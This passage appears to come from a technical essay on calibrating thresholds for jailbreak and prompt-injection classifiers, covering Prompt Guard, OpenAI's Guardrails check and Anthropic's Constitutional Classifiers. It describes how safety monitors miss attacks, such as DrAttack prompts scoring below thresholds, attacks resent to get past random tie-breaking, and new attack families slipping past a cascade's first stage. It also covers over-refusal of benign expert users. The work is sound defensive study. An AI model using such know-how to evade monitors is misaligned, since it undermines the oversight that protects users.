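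The mean scores of the three attack families were 0.79 for GCG, 0.63 for Base64 and 0.05 for DrAttack. The mean over all 220 prompts is 0.52, though hardly any of the attacks had that score. A threshold of 0.52 would catch all the GCG prompts and nearly all the Base64 ones, if their scores are spread as the reported standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 suggest. It would catch no DrAttack prompts, since none of them scored as high as 0.07. The overall detection rate would be about 73%, but that figure doesn't show that nearly all the missed attacks are DrAttack prompts.

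Percentiles of the pooled scores have a different problem. DrAttack prompts make up 27% of the pool and have the lowest scores. To catch 75% of attacks, a developer would set the threshold at the 25th percentile, which is below 0.07. To catch 70%, they would set it at the 30th percentile, which falls among the Base64 scores at perhaps 0.55. Lowering the target by five percentage points therefore raises the threshold about tenfold, and the classifier then misses every DrAttack prompt.

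The position of the jump depends only on how many prompts of each kind the test set contains. With 600 DrAttack prompts instead of 60, the detection rate at the default threshold would fall from 73% to 21% without any change to the filter. The mix in a test set often depends on which attacks were easy to generate.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest using both thresholds: 0.03 for prompts that contain phrases typical of DrAttack, such as a claim to be doing research, and 0.25 for the rest. This limits the false positives to a smaller group of users, which would include real researchers and teachers. But the bound on the false positive rate for that group depends on how many prompts like theirs were in the benign test set. If, say, 50 of the 2,000 benign prompts contained such a phrase and the filter flagged none of them, that would only show that it flags fewer than 6% of such prompts.

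### The 90th percentile of 100 safe items

A percentile well inside the sample is a safer threshold than the sample's highest score, but it is still imprecise when the sample is small. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector for models that read both images and text. It learns the pattern of a model's internal activations on safe inputs and gives a high score to anything that deviates from it. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores of about 100 safe items from the MM-Vet2 benchmark, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%.

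If the threshold is the 90th-lowest of 100 scores, there are 11 gaps above it, and the false positive rate follows a Beta(11, 90) distribution. Its mean is 10.9%, and 95% of the time the rate is between 5.6% and 17.6%. Two teams using the same method on different sets of 100 safe items could therefore easily get false positive rates of 7% and 15%.

The paper doesn't report the realised false positive rates, but its F1 scores make it possible to work some of them out. F1 combines precision and recall:

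F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of safe items flagged and FN the number of attacks missed. The tests used 400 safe items and 400 attacked ones. One rival detector, GradSafe, separated one type of attack perfectly on the model CogVLM, so it must have caught all 400. Its F1 was 0.947, which means that it flagged 45 of the 400 safe items, or 11.2%. On the model LLaVA, the new detector had an F1 of 0.960 against another type of attack, which is possible only if it flagged at most 33 safe items, or 8.3%. Both thresholds came from the same recipe, and both rates are well within the expected range.

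This spread covers only random sampling variation when new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. The error can be much larger when they come from a different source, as an earlier version of the method shows. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for LLaVA at 0.075, the 90th percentile of scores for about 200 items from another benchmark, MOAT. Safe items in MM-Vet2 scored 0.107 on average, higher than any of the MOAT items. More MOAT items would have made the threshold more precise, but it would still have been unsuitable for MM-Vet2.

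### How many benign prompts a target needs

How precisely a threshold can achieve a low false positive rate depends on the number of benign scores at or above it, not on the sample size as such. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n benign scores, the false positive rate averages k/(n + 1), with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√k of that average. In 95% of samples, the actual rate is between about half and 1.7 times the average when k = 10, and within about 20% of the average when k = 100.

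To aim for a false positive rate a, a developer therefore needs about k/a benign prompts:

| Target rate | Minimum for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher | 10 scores at or above the threshold | 100 scores at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The minimum number of prompts comes from the rule of three and requires a threshold at the highest benign score. This threshold is cautious, since the false positive rate will average only about a third of the target, and the filter will miss some attacks that a better-placed threshold would catch. With fewer prompts than the minimum, no threshold based on the ranking of the scores can give 95% confidence.

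With 2,000 benign prompts, as in the Reflex-Guard test, the 99th percentile is roughly the 20th-highest score, and a threshold set there has a true false positive rate between about 0.6% and 1.5%. A threshold for a 0.1% target depends on the two highest scores, and its true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.28%. A sample of 2,000 is too small to set a threshold for a 0.01% target.

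Benign prompts are usually easier to collect than new attacks, because a running service receives them all day, although someone has to check that the highest-scoring ones really are benign. Suppose a developer has 50 new attacks and wants to miss no more than 0.1% of such attacks. A threshold set at the lowest score among the 50 has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, chance of achieving this. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, showed that methods based only on ranks can't guarantee anything useful when the target rate is less than one divided by the number of examples. To get a useful guarantee, a developer has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

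### Extrapolating past the highest score

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such assumptions. In *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (2017), Siffer, Fouque and colleagues trace it to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Scientists then had to work out how high a dike must be so that waves would almost never top it, which meant accounting for waves higher than any on record. Siffer and colleagues applied the same idea to detection thresholds.

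The theory rests on a result similar to the central limit theorem. For most common distributions, the part above a high enough level u has approximately the same form, called the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far scores typically exceed u, and the shape ξ is the tail index that Zhou estimated for toxicity scores. When ξ is negative, scores have an upper limit of u + σ/|ξ|.

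To set a threshold, the developer picks a level u, such as the 95th percentile of the benign scores, and counts the number N of the n scores above it. The developer then fits ξ and σ to the amounts by which those N scores exceed u. For a target false positive rate a, the threshold is

t = u + (σ/ξ) · [ (a·n/N)^(−ξ) − 1 ]

or, when ξ is zero,

t = u + σ · ln( N/(a·n) )

Take 2,000 benign prompts with u = 10, N = 100 and σ = 2, and a target of 0.01%. The quantity a·n/N is then 0.002. The threshold depends heavily on ξ:

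| Shape ξ | Threshold for a 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 17.1 |
| 0 | 22.4 |
| 0.2 | 34.7 |

With 100 scores above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1 when the true value is near zero, so a developer whose fit gives zero can't rule out any of the three. If the developer sets the threshold at 22.4 and the true shape is 0.2, the false positive rate is 0.09%, nine times the target. If the true shape is −0.2, no benign prompt can score above 20, so the threshold is needlessly high. Fits with a heavier tail usually also have a smaller σ, which would narrow the range of thresholds to roughly 18 to 30, but that is still wide if many attacks score in the twenties.

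### When the fitted tail is wrong

The level u has to be high enough for the approximation to hold but low enough to leave plenty of scores above it. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between variance from too few scores and bias from scores outside the tail. Siffer and colleagues start from about 1,000 observations, which leaves 50 above the 95th percentile.

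Two thousand benign prompts are probably too few to estimate ξ reliably for scores like those of a toxicity classifier. In Zhou's pilot, 2,000 prompts left 100 scores above the 95th percentile, and the 95% interval for ξ ran from 0.24 to 1.00. Adding noise to the model seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Every pilot fit had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou requires at least 500 scores above the chosen level before trusting an estimate, which means 10,000 prompts at the 95th percentile.

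A ceiling on the scores can make the estimate of ξ unreliable even in large samples. For one of Zhou's models, the estimate on the same text was 1.21 when u was the 95th percentile and −1.01 when it was the 99th, because 14% of the scores above the 99th percentile were between 0.9 and the maximum of 1. The first estimate implies a very heavy tail, while the second implies a hard limit. Zhou's conversion to log-odds removes the ceiling. Repeating the fit at several nearby values of u is a simple way to detect the problem, since a sound estimate should barely change.

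Some distributions approach the Pareto form so slowly that the fit is poor at any level a developer could use. Gruffaz and colleagues single out the lognormal, which roughly describes NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity scores, and call their own analysis an optimistic scenario. Taking logarithms turns lognormal scores into normal ones, but the fit can still be poor. In theory, the tail of a normal distribution has a shape of zero, meaning it becomes close to exponential at high enough scores. If a developer fits an exponential tail above the 95th percentile and extends it to a false positive rate of 0.01%, the resulting threshold has an actual rate of about 0.001%. The filter would flag about a tenth as many benign prompts as the developer was willing to accept and miss more attacks as a result.

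The same method can extend the lower tail of attack scores, where a developer with only 50 examples most needs help. Gruffaz and colleagues suggest fitting roughly the √n most extreme scores, or seven of the 50 attacks. They also assume the tail is not heavy, because a heavy tail might require a threshold so low that the classifier flags every benign input too.

No fit can account for a kind of prompt that the sample does not contain. Siffer and colleagues designed their method for data with a single peak, but benign traffic mixes chat, code, tables and a dozen languages, each with its own range of scores. If one user in 5,000 pastes in encoded data and every such prompt scores 500, a sample of 2,000 will probably contain none of them, and the fitted tail will not reflect them. These prompts alone would cause false positives on 0.02% of traffic, twice the target in the example above.

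*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) treats a threshold from a fitted tail as an estimate rather than a guarantee about false alarms, and recommends checking it on held-out data. Checking for a false positive rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 fresh benign prompts, none of them flagged, which is also the minimum needed to set the threshold without fitting a tail. A new service can therefore use extrapolation to set a provisional threshold while it collects the benign prompts it still needs to check that threshold.

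## A high average ranking with poor detection at 1% false positives: Llama Prompt Guard

With enough benign prompts, a developer can set a threshold whose false positive rate is close to 1%. At that threshold, a classifier with a good AUROC may still miss many attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard, a series of small open classifiers for jailbreaks and prompt injections, is a clear example. Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, compares two generations of the series on a private benchmark. Meta built the benchmark from datasets it had not used in training, so both the attacks and the benign prompts were unfamiliar to the classifiers.

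| | AUROC, English | Detection rate at 1% false positives, English | AUROC, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

Prompt Guard 1 ranked a random attack above a random benign prompt 98.7% of the time, yet caught only about one attack in five. The larger new model gained 0.011 in AUROC and 76 percentage points in detection. (The accompanying paper by Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), *LlamaFirewall*, prints its AUROC as .98, lower than the old model's. A digit has probably gone missing.)

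### How little the first 1% counts

If D(f) is the detection rate at a false positive rate of f, the area under the ROC curve is

AUROC = ∫₀¹ D(f) df

which is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. The range from 0 to 1% is a hundredth of the total, so it can add at most 0.01. A developer who refuses flagged prompts works entirely within that hundredth.

Suppose 11 of 1,000 benign prompts score above every attack and the other 989 score below every attack, so AUROC is 0.989. A threshold that flags at most ten benign prompts catches no attacks, while one that flags eleven can catch them all. Suppose instead that half the attacks score above every benign prompt and the rest fall evenly among the benign ones. AUROC is only 0.75, but this classifier can catch half the attacks with no false positives.

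AUROC does put a floor under the detection rate. D(f) never falls as f rises, so the share of attacks missed is at least 1 − D(f) everywhere between 0 and f. The area above the curve is therefore at least f · (1 − D(f)), which gives

D(f) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

At a 1% false positive rate, an AUROC of 0.998 guarantees a detection rate of at least 80%, and 0.995 guarantees at least 50%. An AUROC of 0.99 or less guarantees no minimum. At a 0.1% false positive rate, only an AUROC above 0.999 guarantees any detection. Meta reports only AUROC for the multilingual benchmark, a machine translation of the English one into eight languages. From that figure, the 86M model must catch at least about half of those attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The 22M model's AUROC of 0.942 is too low to guarantee any minimum.

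The same arithmetic shows that Prompt Guard 1 did worst at the lowest false positive rates. The area above its curve is 0.013, and the first 1% accounts for at least 0.0079 of that, since the model missed at least 78.8% of attacks throughout that range. That leaves at most 0.0051 for all higher false positive rates, so at a rate of 5% the model must have caught at least 87% of attacks. A few benign prompts in every hundred scored higher than most of the attacks, and the rest scored lower than most of them. A developer who sends flagged prompts to a second check might have been quite happy with this classifier.

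Which of two detectors catches more injections can also depend on the target false positive rate. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested five existing detectors on about 24,000 inputs. Prompt Guard 1 had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 12.8% of injections, while InjecGuard, with an AUROC of 0.765, caught 20.4%. At 0.1%, Prompt Guard 1 caught more, with 9.4% against InjecGuard's 6.6%. Among the detectors that Jacob and colleagues trained themselves, one with an AUROC of 0.971 caught 70.7% of injections at a 1% false positive rate, while a larger one with an AUROC of 0.985 caught 55.6%.

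### What Meta changed

Meta credits the jump in detection to a new training objective. A classifier with two labels computes a number called a logit for each, and the probability of "malicious" depends on the difference between them. Ordinary training keeps pushing that probability closer to zero for benign training prompts, even when it is already far below any useful threshold. The classifier can achieve this by memorising details of those prompts, which doesn't help it classify unfamiliar ones.

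Prompt Guard 2 adds a penalty based on a quantity called energy. In its usual form, energy is

E = −log( exp(z_benign) + exp(z_malicious) )

where the two z's are the logits. Energy is very negative when either logit is large. With a benign logit of 2 and a malicious logit of −2, the energy is about −2 and the malicious probability is already below 2%. With 10 and −10, the energy is −10. Meta penalises large negative energies on benign prompts, so pushing a prompt from the first state to the second earns little or nothing.

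The penalty mainly limits the model's confidence on prompts that already score low, so it affects the upper tail of benign scores only indirectly. According to Meta, it discourages overfitting to the benign training data, so that on unfamiliar data the highest scores reliably go to prompts that resemble known injections. The benchmark results are consistent with this. With each model's threshold set for 1% false positives, Prompt Guard 1 missed 79% of the attacks and the 86M model missed only 2.5%. The benign tail therefore moved down relative to the attacks, though these results don't show whether the benign scores themselves fell.

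It is hard to say how much of this the penalty achieved, because Meta also changed the classifier's scope and training data. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that Prompt Guard 1 was also meant to detect attempts to hijack an agent's goals in general, which caused too many false positives. Prompt Guard 2 covers only explicit jailbreak techniques. Meta also trained it on more data, including attacks its testers had devised against the first version. Isolating the penalty's effect would require a comparison in which only the training objective changed.

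The difference between the two generations is smaller on AgentDojo, a public test of agents that read untrusted text. Meta set each detector's threshold so that false positives reduced the agent's usual task success by 3%. Prompt Guard 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks, and the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2%. The 3% is a loss of task success rather than a false positive rate, and the attacks are different, but we would expect a smaller gap if Prompt Guard 1 performed worst at the lowest false positive rates.

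### Scores squeezed against the maximum

Finding the right threshold can be awkward even when one exists. These are the results that Jacob and colleagues obtained for Prompt Guard 1, counting only its label for injections:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

A false positive rate of about 1% requires a threshold above 0.999. A developer who tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 will miss this range, and storing scores to only three decimals loses the differences between scores within it.

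Classifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict can produce more extreme scores. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one such guard for text and images and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When limited to 1% false positives, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. This loss was not apparent from its F1 score for detecting harmful responses, which averaged 76.6%, close to the 77.3% of ResponseGuard, Na's own classifier, which scores in a single pass without reasoning.

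Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reasoning more directly in *Reasoning's Razor*, by running the same models with and without it. For a safety classifier built on Llama 3, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut the detection rate at 1% false positives from 40.0% to 13.8%. They also stopped the reasoning after each token and read off the probability of "unsafe". For a harmless prompt requesting a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools, this probability started at 9% and reached 99% once the reasoning had turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. Mistakes like this get some of the highest scores, so even a strict threshold can't separate them from real attacks.

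### Ties at the top score

OpenAI's Guardrails library includes a check that asks a language model whether a conversation is a jailbreak attempt and how confident it is, from 0 to 1. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* gives results on 4,000 conversations, half of them benign:

| Model | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% |
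| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0% |

A zero here means that more than 1% of the benign conversations, or over 20 of them, scored at least as high as the top-scoring attack. OpenAI doesn't explain the zeros, but tied scores are probably the cause, since a model that writes down its confidence tends to use a few round numbers. With the default model, the check seems to have only one useful threshold, which supports this explanation. Its precision is 96.8% at both 80% and 90% recall, which means a false positive rate of about 3% in a half-benign sample. At 95% recall, precision drops to 50%, so the check flags as many benign conversations as attacks.

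A classifier with just two scores behaves in much the same way. Suppose it gives 0.95 to 90% of attacks and 3% of benign inputs, and 0.1 to everything else. Its AUROC is 0.935, counting ties as half. The 99th percentile of the benign scores is 0.95, so setting the threshold there, the standard method for a 1% target, flags 3% of benign inputs. Using a higher threshold, or flagging only scores strictly above 0.95, flags no benign inputs but also no attacks. OpenAI suggests raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 to reduce false positives, which would make no difference here.

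Trained classifiers can also produce tied scores. One of the detectors that Jacob and colleagues trained caught 31.5% of injections at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.05%, they had to record its detection rate as zero because no threshold below 1.0 met the target.

### Reading logits instead

The most useful remedy is to take the score from the model's logits instead of asking the model to state a number. After the prompt, or after the reasoning if there is any, the developer supplies the beginning of the answer and reads the logits for the two possible next words:

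score = z_unsafe − z_safe

This difference is the log-odds of "unsafe", and it has no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99988 become log-odds of 6.9 and 9.0, which are easy to tell apart. Rounding also affects probabilities near 1 more than it affects log-odds. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, there is no value between about 0.996 and 1, so a probability of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1.

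Chegini and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence as scores from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. At 1% false positives, the average detection rate over nine safety datasets was 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence, which detected nothing on five of the datasets. The two scores ranked inputs similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8, so the coarse scale of stated confidence probably accounts for much of the difference. Not every hosted model gives developers access to token probabilities.

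Using logits cannot correct a wrong ranking. The scores behind the fall from 40.0% to 13.8% were already taken from logits, and the fall happened because reasoning had placed harmless inputs above real attacks. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning can improve the ranking. When Chegini and colleagues used QwQ-32B to check answers against source documents, detection of unsupported answers at 1% false positives was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without it and 58.0% with the average. Repeating the same reasoning several times is less promising. Na found that a fresh run changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text, so most tied inputs would probably stay tied.

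### The cost of breaking ties at random

If only tied scores are available, a developer can still reach the target by flagging a random share of the tied inputs. The share is

q = (a − F_above) / F_tied

where a is the target false positive rate, F_above is the share of benign inputs scoring above the tie, and F_tied is the share in it. In the two-score example q is (1% − 0)/3%, or one in three. False positives fall from 3% to 1%, and detection falls from 90% to 30%.

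Someone whose attack is in the tied group can then send it again. With three independent draws, at least one copy gets through 96% of the time. Deriving the draw from the text gives identical copies the same result, but changing a word produces a new draw. Two people who ask the same harmless question in slightly different words may also get different answers, for no reason anyone could explain. Random selection makes more sense for choosing which flagged inputs to review when reviewers have time for only a third of them.

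Random tie-breaking has a different purpose in evaluations. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of error detection in image classifiers, averages its results over random orderings of tied examples so that the order of the data file cannot affect them. For a safety classifier, such an average can describe an operating point that the deployed system never uses. The two-score classifier would get a detection rate of 30% at 1% false positives, but without a random draw it can only detect 90% at 3% false positives or flag nothing.

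### What AUROC is still good for

AUROC compares every attack with every benign input, so on a small test set it is often more stable than detection at a strict threshold. In OpenAI's *NSFW Text Detection*, which tests four models on social media posts, AUROC ranges from 0.952 to 0.963 and detection at 1% false positives ranges from 3.4% to 10.0%. The test set has only 500 benign posts, so the five with the highest scores determine the threshold, and a few wrong labels could make the detection rate badly misleading. AUROC is reasonable for comparing early designs on such a test set.

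AUROC also helps distinguish a badly placed threshold from a poor ranking, which is why Shire and Kim report it alongside the two error rates in their study of probes after a model update. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that Prompt Guard 1 missed no attacks on one benchmark but flagged 89% of benign inputs, with an AUROC of 0.92. By the inequality above, a threshold with a 40% false positive rate would catch at least 80% of those attacks, so moving the threshold would help considerably. On a second benchmark, the model flagged 84% of benign inputs with an AUROC of 0.75. The inequality then guarantees only 37.5% detection at the same false positive rate, so a developer might be better off with another classifier.

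## A threshold set from a refusal budget: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can also first decide how many ordinary conversations to refuse, then compare classifiers on the attacks they stop within that budget. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after their constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content that a language model uses to generate the training examples.

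Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the budget at 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT after agreeing to share them. This is the percentile recipe again:

t = Q₀.₉₉₉( scores of the WildChat conversations )

With 20,000 conversations, the developer sorts the scores and sets t to the 20th-highest. If a classifier scores an answer repeatedly while the model writes it, the developer uses the highest score from that conversation. Each classifier gets its own t, so their scores can be on different scales, such as probabilities and logits. Each classifier refuses 20 of the 20,000 conversations, though not necessarily the same 20, and the developer can compare how many attacks each lets through.

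Cunningham and colleagues tested several designs this way on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system so that its developer can fix it. Every design had the same 0.1% refusal budget, so none could appear better just by refusing more. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against a linear probe that read every layer of the model, and more succeeded against probes that read fewer layers.

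The first generation had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and refused if either score exceeded its threshold, so many pairs of thresholds use up the same refusal budget. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, searched these pairs for the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on the false-positive rate: at most 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 5% on those with one turn, and at most 5 points above the unguarded model's on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

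### From 0.1% of WildChat to real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues also give the share of Anthropic's own traffic that four systems refused:

| System | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier: reads input and output together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade: a cheap classifier, then a better one | 0.036% |
| Production system: a probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 0.050% |

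The first three rates come from each system's first week on live traffic. The last comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without affecting what users saw.

All four rates are below 0.1%, probably largely because WildChat contains many toxic conversations, while a commercial service may get more coding and office work. The thresholds also have sampling error, since even in a sample of 10,000 conversations, only about ten score at or above a 0.1% threshold. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier also prevents some refusals that the second would have made alone. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they set the final threshold for the production system, which had a rate of 0.050%, so they may not have based it on a 0.1% target.

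The rate can also rise when the traffic comes from a different source. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for several safety monitors to flag 1% of benign WildChat prompts. On another public chat log, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. According to *ConformalGuard* (2026), a threshold set on benign data guarantees its false positive rate only if the new benign inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning they could have come from the same random draw. ChatGPT conversations aren't exchangeable with Claude conversations, so Anthropic had to measure the rate again on its own traffic.

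Tied scores can cause a threshold to exceed its budget even when the traffic is similar. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of fraud by AI agents that spend money, uses one threshold to flag sessions and a higher one to block them. In three runs, the flagging threshold caught 6.5% to 7.6% of clean sessions, within its 10% budget. The blocking threshold caught 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%, and exceeded its 1% budget in two of the runs because many clean sessions shared the highest score.

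### Nineteen conversations behind the 0.38%

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which is 19 conversations. If the classifiers caused all 19, the 95% interval for the increase is 0.23% to 0.59%.

Anthropic's announcement of that work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase as not statistically significant. That would be correct for two separate samples of 5,000 conversations if the systems refused an average of about 1% or more. But Sharma and colleagues seem to have tested both systems on the same conversations, and adding a classifier can only add refusals. If the model's own answers were the same in both tests, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, so the increase is real. If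 the model generated new answers for each test, some of the 19 could be due to random variation in its own refusals.

Anthropic later described the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of queries. If each conversation contains five queries, refusing 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations. The classifiers also covered different subjects, since the 2025 ones screened only for chemical weapons.

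The 0.073% for the last-generation design is a better baseline, because Cunningham and colleagues retested that design with a budget of 0.1%. The final system's 0.050% is about a third lower, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one. So most of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from the tighter budget and the change of units, although the underlying models and the constitution had changed too. Developers partly choose the refusal rate, so the more impressive result is that the newer systems also appeared harder to break.

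Refusal rates and robustness results can also come from different operating points. Before Sharma and colleagues published their paper, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. That prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version covering the same topics refused about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure is for the chemical-weapons classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues tested on automated attacks. No single system in that work had both the 0.38% figure and the prototype's result against human attackers. In a public demo on chemical weapons in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak.

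### Who gets the refusals

A refusal budget for all conversations allows much higher refusal rates for some users. If a group sends a share s of the conversations, its refusal rate can be as high as a/s under a total budget of a. With a budget of 0.1%, a system could refuse 5% of chemistry conversations if they make up 2% of the total.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The unguarded model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase on general traffic. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% on graduate-level ones from GPQA. People with expert questions are therefore the most likely to be refused by mistake, and an average over all users hides this. A developer could set a second limit on refusals for chemistry alone,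 as Sharma and colleagues did for OR-Bench, but would need enough chemistry conversations to measure the refusal rate.

The right size for the budget depends on what happens after a flag. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in up to 5% of sessions. Users then got an answer from a less capable model, which is a smaller loss than a refusal. The 5% is also less extreme than it looks next to 0.1%, because a session can contain many exchanges. If one exchange in 1,000 triggers a safeguard at random, the chance of at least one trigger in a session of 50 exchanges is

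1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

### Flag rate and false positive rate

Nobody labels production traffic as benign or harmful in advance, so the 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the system would refuse. Some of those queries may be real attacks. If π is the base rate (the share of attacks in the traffic), D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

flag rate = π · D + (1 − π) · F

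Suppose the flag rate is 0.05% and the system catches 90% of attacks. These are the false positive rates for several invented base rates:

| Attacks in traffic | False positive rate | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.050% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.023% | 54% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

If a classifier flags attacks at least as often as benign inputs, its false positive rate is at most its flag rate. Treating the 0.05% flag rate as a false positive rate therefore overstates how often the classifier flags benign inputs, if anything. Comparing systems by flag rate is riskier, because a system can also lower its flag rate by missing more attacks. The difference between the two rates hardly matters for the early prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, since nearly all of that traffic must have been benign.

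The refusal rate and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, but Anthropic's own summary describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The United Nations University article *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’* repeats the figure as a false positive rate. Reports on the safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 also used different measures. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions. These can both be true if nearly all the earlier interventions were false positives, or if the number of correct interventions fell by a similar share. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows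 people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities.

A developer can estimate the false positive rate by having people label a random sample of the flagged queries. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate is close to the flag rate multiplied by the share of flagged queries that are benign. If 120 of 200 sampled queries are benign and the flag rate is 0.05%, the false positive rate is about 0.030%, with a 95% interval of 0.027% to 0.033%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read the unflagged traffic, but finding out how many attacks the system missed is much harder.

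WildChat has the same problem when used as a calibration set. If eight of the 20 highest-scoring conversations in a sample of 20,000 are real requests for help with weapons, the false positive rate at that threshold is 0.06%, not 0.1%. A developer who removes the eight can lower the threshold until it flags 20 benign conversations, which will probably catch more attacks. The developer only needs to check the highest-scoring conversations.

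### One threshold from attacks, one from benign conversations

Running a good classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put one that needs less compute in front of it. If the first classifier flags an exchange, the second determines whether to refuse. The team set the two thresholds from opposite distributions.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold at a low percentile of attack scores, so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. They did not fix the share of benign traffic it could flag. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, which would be far too high as a refusal rate, but escalation alone doesn't affect users. The researchers set the second threshold at the 99.9th percentile of WildChat scores, calculated as if the second classifier read every conversation.

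The cost follows from the first threshold. The first classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the second, so with 10% escalation the average cost, in units of one second-stage check, is

1/3 + 0.10 · 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. The production system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. It therefore uses about 0.055 units, nearly eight times less, which also matches the paper. Because the probe uses so little compute, halving the escalation rate would halve the total.

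Raising the first threshold to save money can let attacks through, however, because the cascade stops an attack only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags a share D₁ of attacks and the second would flag D₂ by itself, the detection rate D of the cascade satisfies

D₁ + D₂ − 1 ≤ D ≤ the smaller of D₁ and D₂

If the first stage detects 99% of attacks and the second detects 90%, the cascade catches between 89% and 90%. If the first stage detects only 80%, the cascade catches at most 80%, however good the second classifier is. D₁, the first stage's detection rate, is measured on attacks that red-teamers had already tried, so it doesn't account for a new attack family that scores low on the first stage and never reaches the second.

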